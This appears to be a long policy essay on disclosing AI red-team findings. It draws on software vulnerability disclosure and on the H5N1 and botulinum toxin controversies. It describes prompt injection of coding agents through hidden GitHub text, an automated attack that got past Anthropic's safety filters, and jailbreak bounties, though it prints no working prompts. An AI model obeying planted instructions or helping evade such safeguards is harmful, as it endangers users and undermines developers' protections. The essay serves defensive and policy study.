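Security firms have better data on software flaws than anyone has on jailbreaks. Some flaws have public proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation the company observed of such flaws from January to June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release.

CrowdStrike's 88% figure covers only exploitation that the company saw. It leaves out published attack code that nobody used, so it does not mean that attackers used 88% of all such code. Press coverage can lose this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported that the gap between release and use was under 48 hours "in 88% of cases". The same article noted that the 2026 edition had begun to count automated attacks as well as those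 carried out by hand, so its figures may not be comparable with those in earlier editions. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

One of its cases shows how mixed the early use of public exploit code can be. On 29 April 2026, the day a flaw in Linux became public, a researcher released a working exploit for it. CrowdStrike saw widespread use the next day, but about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were tests based on the public code. Some of the testers may have been defenders checking their own machines. Activity linked to Belarus appeared after just over 20 hours, which is less time than many organisations need to install a patch.

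Other published attacks are rarely used. Researchers have repeatedly hijacked AI coding agents by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agents will read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for real cases in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 43 hidden attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million. They then replayed the attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once a filter had removed the hidden text.

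In an earlier check of a month of GitHub text, 29 of the 123 passages that matched a list of suspicious phrases were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks. People were evidently discussing the method far more than they were using it. However, the main search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would have missed attacks in visible text. About one in five attackers also named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields, so not all of them were careless imitators.

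What an attacker can gain and how much work it takes may explain the difference between the two kinds of attack. A ready-made exploit for a common operating system works on many machines, whereas a planted instruction often has to suit one project's agent. Jailbreaks vary in the same way, and a universal template is closer to the ready-made exploit.

People can also train a model on published harmful answers to weaken its safeguards.

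### What defenders gain

A developer can learn a lot from very few attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. The researchers used six attack strategies and three language models, each protected by a filter that checked incoming messages. For each strategy, they gave a language model the observed examples, had it write 1,000 similar ones, and used these to build defences in five ways.

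The best defence, retraining the filter on one example of each strategy, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions that were not in the training data by 93.6%. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Generating more variants of each example also helped a lot, so a defender can partly make up for a shortage of real attacks with computing power.

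The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the attack is subtle. The models are also old by now. But the approach has caught on, and one of Anthropic's risk reports lists rapid response and a bug bounty programme among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons.

Defenders have to keep learning because attackers change their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the website JailbreakChat to model how the popularity of jailbreaks shifted during 2023. In its model, novices choose prompts with many votes, while experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. A filter trained once on old examples would tend to miss newer prompts, which experienced users adopt first.

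Knowing about an attack does not guarantee a defence. Zhu and colleagues ran a powerful automated attack against the filters that protected three of Anthropic's models, and between 92% and 100% of their test queries got through the latest version. They used only 25 harmful biology questions, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a well-resourced attacker had a good chance of getting through. Publishing the details of such an attack before a fix exists would help attackers immediately and defenders only later.

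Evidence of this kind mostly supports telling the developer, though people often cite it as a reason to publish. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the defence needed one example of each strategy, which the developer could have received in a private report. Wider publication has an added benefit when the finder doesn't know who else is affected. A small company that has built a product on an open-weight model, for example, may only be able to learn about the problem from a paper. Other researchers may also find a better fix than the developer would. To count these gains in the estimate, the holder would need to know how many such companies and researchers exist and how many would act.

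### Software, locks and bombs

AI researchers took much of their thinking about publication from computer security. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it called the gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics drew on computer security too. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. University of Washington researchers published the code for Grover, a system that generates fake news, partly so that others could build defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that the danger was a reason for more openness.

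Shevlane and Dafoe thought that conclusions borrowed from computer security might not hold for AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well discover the same one anyway. Publication looks worse where these conditions fail. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. By his own account, the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Similarly, publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country build nuclear weapons without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

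Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the misuse of AI often exploits people's ordinary habits, which are difficult to patch. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant share of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

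Supporters of full disclosure reply that attackers will find a flaw anyway, and that defenders can't prepare for an attack they don't know about. They distrust "security through obscurity", which is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. The legal scholar Peter Swire made a related argument that flaws in open-source software are hard to keep secret, and that public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix the code. An army gets no comparable benefit from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it.

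Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before jailbreaks were common, and none of their examples exactly matches a red-team record. A jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers is much like a flaw in a website, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once. The computer security argument for publishing is strongest in this case, at least after the developer has had time to act. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the master key, because its maker cannot patch every copy. A correct weapons protocol is closest to the centrifuge design. It has no patch, and knowing how to carry out an attack may be of little use in defending against one.

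One transcript can contain a general weakness, a prompt that exploits it, and the harmful protocol the model produced in response. A team could publish the weakness, give the prompt to affected developers, and keep the protocol from almost everyone. The case for full disclosure applies to flaws that somebody can fix, so it offers little support for publishing the protocol.

### When publication cannot be undone

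Published material stays public, but it can become less harmful. A prompt matters little once nobody uses the only models it works on, while a correct protocol doesn't lose its value in this way.

A withheld record can still be published later, which is a good reason to wait when the facts are uncertain. But waiting can also cause harm that nobody can undo. People may suffer attacks that a warning would have prevented, or buy a product whose weaknesses its maker has not disclosed. A useful delay needs a purpose and an end, such as the date when a fix will be ready.

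Silence is also hard to maintain when several groups have made the same finding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose that all the members want what is best for the world, and each independently estimates the value of publication. Some will estimate too high and others too low. Even if publication would be harmful, it will happen if the most optimistic member overestimates its value enough to think it would be good. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the prize.

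If *N* groups hold a finding, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of making an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With five groups it is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%. These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same adviser and make the same mistakes, the chance could be as low as 10%.

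Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb worked and published it in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism at the time, and all had kept it secret. The staff published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions, and they accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb.

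Groups could reduce the problem by discussing the finding with each other, but if the information is dangerous, the discussion may itself be a leak. They can also become more cautious without any contact. In one version of the model, a group deciding alone should act if it estimates that the value of acting is above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error in a group's estimate. A red team that suspects others have the same finding should therefore publish only if the benefits look clearly greater than the harm, since a slight advantage may only appear because of the team's own error.

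The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block publication. If ten people must approve a useful paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the paper has about a 65% chance of being blocked. A company that gives every department a veto over its safety reports should expect to withhold too much.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people who act alone have done more good than harm. It points out that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt that following their principle throughout history would have helped. Many important advances came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says well-meaning people who publish alone are a minor part of that danger. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, also on LessWrong, argues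 that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. This holds in the mathematical model, but real teams may not know how many others have the same finding or how often they are wrong.

### If ten groups found it, an attacker may have it too

The number of groups can also be a reason to publish. If ten groups have independently found the same weakness, it can't be very hard to find, and an attacker may already know about it. Keeping it secret would then mostly leave defenders uninformed.

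The estimate of added harm accounts for the chance that an attacker would get the same information anyway. If that chance is 50%, the attacker's expected gain from publication falls by half. If it is 90%, the gain falls by nine tenths. For a weapons protocol, even a tenth of the original harm may be too much, but for a common jailbreak the remaining harm could easily be smaller than the benefit to defenders.

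The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery, but he could not tell from this which of them would use it. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat.

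Rediscovery may be getting faster. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google caught the exploit before a planned large-scale attack and thinks it may have prevented that attack. As more people use AI to look for flaws, a red team has less reason to assume that it alone has found a particular weakness.

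What the ten discoveries show about attackers depends on who made them. If ten hobbyists with no special equipment find the same jailbreak, a fraudster could probably find it too. Ten well-funded laboratories may have skills and equipment that most attackers lack, as did the two laboratories behind the disputed influenza papers of 2012. Anthropic and OpenAI both used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses, so their success is better evidence of what a rival state could find than of what a criminal with a public chatbot could. Secrecy can still protect people from less capable attackers, at least until similar models become widely available.

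Shevlane and Dafoe also accept that publishing a finding is less worrying if attackers are likely to discover it independently. But they reject the argument that another research group will publish it anyway, because every group could use that excuse, and the finding would then be released even if each group preferred to keep it private. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

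## What biology learned from dual-use research

Biologists had to answer that question in public in 2011, after two laboratories separately altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was dual-use research, which is done for good ends but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. The dispute over the two papers, and a smaller one over a toxin gene two years later, tested most of the options that an AI red team has for handling a dangerous record.

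### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted a paper on H5N1 flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily among them, and nobody had known whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. The two papers showed that it could, based on experiments in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This finding made a natural pandemic more plausible. The papers also described the mutations responsible, which someone might have used to build such a virus.

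That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. The NSABB is a panel of experts that advises the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the research, and other parts of government. It could only make recommendations, and by then the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described his at a conference in Malta. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work, so that health officials would be warned without would-be attackers learning the methods.

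But laboratories in countries where H5N1 circulates needed the methods to know which mutations to look for in samples from birds. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, send them the missing pages, and stop them from passing the pages on. Officials never found a workable way to do this. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (March 2012) still called for such a mechanism and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

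Meanwhile, flu researchers had agreed to pause experiments of this kind. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service, reported in *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* that the pause lasted a year, until 40 of the researchers declared it over. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, health officials and the two teams in Geneva. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified some points about their results. The participants concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay than to publish parts of them quickly, and they saw no prospect of setting up a system for selective sharing in time.

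Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific corrections.

The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information useful to public health, and would cooperate less. The six dissenters concluded that the manuscript would enable near-term misuse. They doubted that health agencies could benefit soon, since existing surveillance was not fast enough to catch such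 a virus before it spread. They also feared that a focus on these mutations might distract from more important ones in nature.

Eighteen specialists had the authors in the room and a classified briefing, and still could not agree on how much one paper would help an attacker. A red team that leaves this judgement to one engineer should not put much trust in the answer.

The Dutch government then claimed that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to an American journal, because European export rules cover some technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. Fouchier thought his work was exempt as basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's employer still challenged the licence requirement in court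 and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a scientific paper can require an export licence.

### The toxin gene

The next team to withhold genetic details did so on its own initiative. In 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at California's public health department described bacteria from a baby with botulism. The bacteria made what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The researchers consulted several government agencies, then withheld the toxin gene's sequence because there was no working antitoxin. An editor told Scientific American that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the arrangement without those agencies' views. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

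Unlike the flu plan, this plan set a condition for ending the secrecy. But it kept other laboratories waiting. NPR (2014) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacteria in 2011 and did not receive them until January 2014. A scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute told NPR that having the information two years earlier would have given his laboratory a head start.

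Once other laboratories had the bacteria, the toxin began to look less alarming. It turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. In NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014), a CDC official explained that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile contained antibodies against the toxin, and CDC tests showed that the antitoxin protected mice. That December, a little over a year after the first papers, a group that included Food and Drug Administration scientists ended the secrecy by publishing a draft genome of the bacteria, including the toxin gene.

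The original alarm had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reported that existing antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less potent against this toxin than against the standard toxins. Nobody can tell whether the secrecy stopped an attack. The harm it did is easier to see. That harm would have been much greater if the toxin had been untreatable, as Arnon first feared, because those are the toxins that other laboratories most need to start work on early.

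### How US oversight developed

The US government announced its first general policy on funded dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the board was discussing the flu papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the policy made federal agencies review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Later policies added reviewers and moved more of the checking to before the work began.

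| Policy | Who reviews | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The agency that funds the work | Proposals and current projects | Require precautions, or refuse or end funding |
| 2014 | A committee at the researcher's institution | Before and during the work | Draw up a plan to reduce the risk, for the agency's approval |
| 2017 | A health department panel, for possible pandemic pathogens | Before funding | Advise the agency |
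| 2024 | The researcher, the institution and the agency, plus a department panel for the riskiest work | Before and during the work | Advise the agency, which decides on funding |
| 2026 | The researcher, the institution and one federal review body | Before funding, then at least yearly by the institution | Advise the agency, which may not fund banned research |

The weak point was that funders decided which experiments the panels saw. According to Reason (2025), the panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether it reviewed so few because few qualified or because funders protected their own projects. The 2024 policy still left it to funders such as the NIH to decide which experiments needed the tougher review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had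 long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways.

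The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and defines danger by outcome. Agencies may not fund research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily, and serious harm to society could follow. This rule would probably have barred funding for both ferret studies. The harm can include an information hazard, so a reviewer has to consider what people could do with the findings as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

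Research that only might produce a banned result can still get funding after review. The researcher first declares in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy. A committee of at least five people at the institution, none with a conflict of interest, then helps write an assessment and a plan to avoid the banned results. Finally, a single federal body has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared free of this risk. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to report can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

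The government has much less power over publication. A project's risk plan may include warning a journal before submission, and if the journal asks, an author must describe the precautions taken. The policy suggests that journals consider a stricter review than usual.

Reactions to the policy were mixed. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the broad definitions would hold back work on infectious disease. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Defining research by its outcome covers agents that a list of 15 would miss, but it is harder to apply than a list because researchers have to guess how reviewers will interpret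 the definition.

In late 2026 the system was still not fully in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own rules. The policy called for those rules by mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes that includes an NIH notice of 16 November, still listed them as pending.

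### Biology done on a computer

These policies were a poor fit for biologists who work only with data and software. In April 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on publishing such research. Valda Vinson, of *Science*, and Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The summary, National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), notes that safeguards had focused mainly on laboratories where people handle biological materials. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

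Workshop participants discussed how to share models and tools as well as study results, a question red teams also face with attack code. They suggested stricter oversight for riskier work, assessing risk early, and using training and publication standards to build better habits. These were individual suggestions, not recommendations from the Academies. Publication standards could also influence researchers who never apply for a grant, since they usually still want to publish.

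The 2026 policy places few limits on computational work. It applies when someone proposes to make an agent designed on a computer, but it does not ban the design work unless a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also points out that the policy does little to restrict AI, which a group of federal agencies will monitor. Urbina searched for toxic molecules entirely on a computer. A similar search for dangerous proteins could go ahead under this policy, although its output might need as much protection as his list did.

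### Reviewing red-teaming before it starts

The board concluded from the flu dispute that institutions should deal with dual-use concerns early in a project. By the time the board saw the papers, several people already had the results, and every remaining option had a serious drawback.

Before an AI red team starts work, a reviewer can ask whether a harmless task would reveal the same weakness, who will see the output, and when the tester should stop. Ana, the contractor who got a chatbot to help with a dangerous chemical, could have agreed to stop as soon as the reply became specific and to send it to one named engineer. The bug report could then have given the template without the full reply, and there would have been no complete reply to put in the appendix or the dataset.

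The biologists' timetable doesn't suit AI red-teaming, though. Nobody could review every automated attack in advance, let alone spend 90 days on each, and a developer may replace the model within 90 days. It makes more sense to review the plan for a whole series of tests and to borrow the rule about stopping and reporting within 24 hours. That rule is useful because tests often produce unexpected results. For example, a tester trying to get insults from a chatbot may get working malware.

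Red teams also have to decide whether to set limits with a list of subjects, a general definition, or both. "No nerve agents" is clear but incomplete, while "nothing that gives serious uplift" covers more but requires an expert to apply it. To use both, a team could keep a short list of subjects that always go to a specialist and require its members to ask about anything else that looks dangerous.

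### Who gets the missing part

Redaction failed in the flu dispute because the board proposed it before anyone had worked out how to deliver the withheld methods. In the toxin case the team did redact, but the CDC waited years for the bacteria. Redaction works when the people who need the withheld material can get it promptly, as biologists later arranged for the Paraphrase Project, a study of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders.

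A red team that has broken a hosted chatbot is in a better position, because it mainly needs to get the prompt to the developer, which it can do privately. The problem returns with open-weight models, because hundreds of companies may have built products on one. The finder has no list of them and no way to tell a small start-up from someone posing as one. A paper that offers its full prompts "on request" has the same problem if nobody has decided who will answer the requests or what counts as a good reason for asking.

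Arnon's team would also have benefited from more outside checking. One laboratory both claimed that the toxin was untreatable and held the bacteria needed to test that claim. If a red team withholds a transcript because it contains a correct weapons procedure, at least one independent specialist should check whether the procedure is correct.

### Reviewers with a stake

The NIH both funded the flu studies and received the board's advice on them. Later policies kept funders in a similar double role. The 2026 policy is meant to reduce this conflict by having the federal review body publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set up the body and still make the final decisions.

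AI companies have a stronger stake, since the company that built the model often pays for the testing and decides what to release. Their bias may also be the opposite of a biology funder's. The funder has a reason to approve too much because it wants its projects to succeed, while an AI company with an embarrassing finding has a reason to withhold too much. Academic red-teamers have a reason to publish too much, because a striking attack makes a better paper. A reviewer from outside both AI companies and academia would help, although most people who understand the material well enough to judge it work in one or the other. Publishing the number of findings withheld, with the general reasons, would give outsiders something to check and reveal very little to attackers.

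### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can patch a hosted model, unlike a virus. They can often block a jailbreak within weeks, so a delay in publication can have a definite end, whereas Arnon's team waited for a treatment without knowing when one would arrive. This advantage doesn't extend to open-weight models or to elicited content, which can be as lasting a hazard as Fouchier's methods section.

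A jailbreak is also far cheaper to replicate than the ferret experiments, which required a high-containment laboratory, live animals and rare skills. It takes only a copied prompt and perhaps a few cents. Secrecy therefore delays replication less, especially now that programs such as Jailbreak Foundry can rebuild an attack from its published description. But false alarms needn't last as long. Outsiders took more than a year to show that the toxin was treatable. A developer with the prompt can check in minutes whether it gets past the safeguards, though judging whether the model's answer is correct still takes an expert.

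Biology and AI differ most in who has to follow the rules. The US oversees biology mostly through conditions on federal funding, and losing that funding is the harshest penalty in the 2026 policy itself. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and may become ineligible for it later if they don't. The policy covers only the life sciences, and the threat of losing federal funding would mean little to AI developers anyway, because they mostly pay for their own red-teaming.

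Biology has not solved this problem either. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would take a new law. The new federal rules on buying synthetic DNA have the same gap, since they bind only researchers with federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend these rules to everyone, and that the text to do so already exists.

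## Telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public

Unlike a flu virus, most software has a manufacturer who can repair it, and security researchers take advantage of this through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, and publishes later on agreed terms. This suits many jailbreaks, but it assumes that somebody is responsible for the flaw and can fix it within a few months, which is often untrue of AI models.

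### How it works in software

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which has its own international standard. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, and they often agree on a publication date. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users. Then the vendor, the finder or both publish the flaw, with advice for anyone who still has to protect a system. If all goes well, most targets already have the fix by the time attackers read the announcement.

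A set publication date gives the finder of a flaw some leverage over the vendor. Without one, the vendor can save money by leaving the flaw unfixed and asking the finder to keep quiet a little longer. Lent and colleagues advise AI researchers to give 60 to 90 days' notice, and note that some organisations are still notorious for trying to hide flaws in their products.

Sometimes there is no vendor to tell. Lent and colleagues take an example from earlier work on security ethics, in which a medical device implanted in many patients has a flaw and its maker has gone out of business. If the finder published the flaw, patients would learn of a danger they can do little about, and attackers would learn of it too. For difficult cases like this, computer security has emergency response teams, or CERTs, where a finder can report a flaw without telling the public.

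A finder who skips the private report can also leave a peer reviewer with conflicting duties. Suppose a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous manuscript describing a serious flaw in the company's product. Telling the company would protect its users but break the reviewer's duty of confidentiality to the authors. This could easily happen with jailbreak papers, because many of the people qualified to review them work for AI developers. Authors can avoid this conflict by telling the company before they submit.

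### What changes with AI models

A jailbreak is often harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. The developer may have to retrain the model or a filter to recognise it, and the retrained version may block the reported wording but let a paraphrase through. The retrained filter that Peng and colleagues tested mostly avoided this problem, but the automated attack by Zhu and colleagues still got past Anthropic's filters.

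A finder and a developer who agree to publish "after the fix" should therefore agree on what counts as a fix. For example, once the developer reports a fix, the finder could try 50 new variants of the prompt. If one or two still work, publishing a description of the weakness gives attackers little help. If 30 still work, the developer has blocked only the original wording, and the two sides need a new publication date.

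Some flaws have no quick fix. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training image models. Its makers took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to either retrain them or accept the risk that the models would produce illegal images. Lent and colleagues think disclosure was still worthwhile because the companies could at least make that choice knowingly.

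One jailbreak may work on many companies' models, even if those models share no code. Finders must test each model to learn which companies are affected, then write to each one. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can scale up an experiment with more computing power, but not their careful correspondence with developers. A team that automatically tests ten models from seven companies could have seven contacts and seven timetables. It then has to wait for the slowest company or publish while some models are still vulnerable.

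Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of seven companies independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the prompt before publication, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. This risk is a reason to send each company only what it needs. A company whose model resists the attack may not need the working prompt.

Although the maker of an open-weight model cannot patch every copy, Lent and colleagues recommend making a reasonable effort to contact the maker, by email or by opening an issue on the page that hosts the model. Such issues are often public, so it is safer to use one to ask for a private address than to post the prompt there. Companies that have built products on the model can then put a filter in front of it. After they have had time to do so, delaying publication further mainly keeps the prompt from people who would use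 it on unprotected copies. Whether further delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm those copies could do, and very little on the maker's progress on its next version.

Fixing a model does not make the dangerous content it has already produced any safer, so a finder who promises to publish their findings after 90 days should exclude that content from the promise.

### Reporting forms and bounties

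Most companies that offer models as a service have some way for outsiders to report faults, according to Lent and colleagues, but companies designed many of these channels for ordinary software. In 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report flaws, but it excluded jailbreaks. It explained that problems with a model's behaviour were not separate bugs that it could fix directly, and asked people to report them on a different form, without payment.

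By 2025 companies were paying for jailbreaks in the areas that worried them most. That July, OpenAI invited researchers to attack the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get answers to all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and their communications with the company. OpenAI ran another biology bounty in 2026, also with confidentiality terms. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak of the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction.

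The companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A winning prompt gets a model to answer dangerous questions about biology, and the questions reveal what the company's experts fear. A tester who posted either before a fix was ready would make it available to everyone. Confidentiality also lets a company invite people to attack safeguards it has not yet released.

Testers object that these agreements remove the part of coordinated disclosure that protects the public from the vendor. If a tester can never publish, the company has no deadline for fixing the flaw, and nobody outside can check whether it did or learn how many other people found the same one. Academics, who depend on publishing, may be unable to use months of work. When only the first tester to succeed earns the main prize, the others may accept the same silence for little or no pay.

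The terms can also leave other companies exposed. Suppose the contractor Ana discovers that her template also works on two rival chatbots. If her contract, though meant to keep people safe, forbids her to discuss the template with outsiders, she cannot warn the rivals, and their users stay at risk.

A company could meet most of these objections without releasing anything dangerous. It could keep the prompts, replies and test questions confidential indefinitely, but let testers report the flaw privately to other affected developers. After a fixed period, it could also let testers say publicly that they had found a universal jailbreak, which model they had found it in, and whether it still worked. This would embarrass the company somewhat, but attackers would learn little from it once a fix was in place.

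### Sharing among developers

Ana's client could also warn its rivals itself. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. The first companies to take part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May 2026, sets out three kinds of information that they may exchange:

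- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or hacking

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their safeguards, designing tests or creating training data to close a known gap. Without such limits, a company might hesitate to tell competitors about its failures. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

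It is hard to tell how well this works. The Forum says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year, but the brief does not give the number of reports or describe any fixes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the sharing was implemented and used. Some secrecy about the jailbreaks is reasonable, but the Forum could publish how many its members exchanged and how long the fixes took.

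The agreement also leaves out many who need to know, since its six members include no Chinese developers and none of the small businesses that build products on other people's models. The Frontier Model Forum wants to bring in more AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also mentions plans to develop and share safety material that is "too sensitive to release publicly".

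The May brief distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns, probably correctly, that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. But if lawmakers keep sharing from triggering that duty and make no other arrangement, six companies could all know about a serious jailbreak without the regulator knowing.

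### A common report and legal protection

Outside researchers from fields including software security, machine learning and law have proposed a system that would be open to more people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard report for flaws in AI systems, with details such as the system and version, what went wrong, and how to reproduce it. A finder could then send much the same report to every affected company, and the companies could sort incoming reports more quickly. The paper also proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, so a small research team wouldn't have to find them all.

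Longpre and colleagues also want developers to promise legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a tester who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach and could lose the account needed to continue the research. Lent and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's guidelines already tell prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but this exemption is not written into law.

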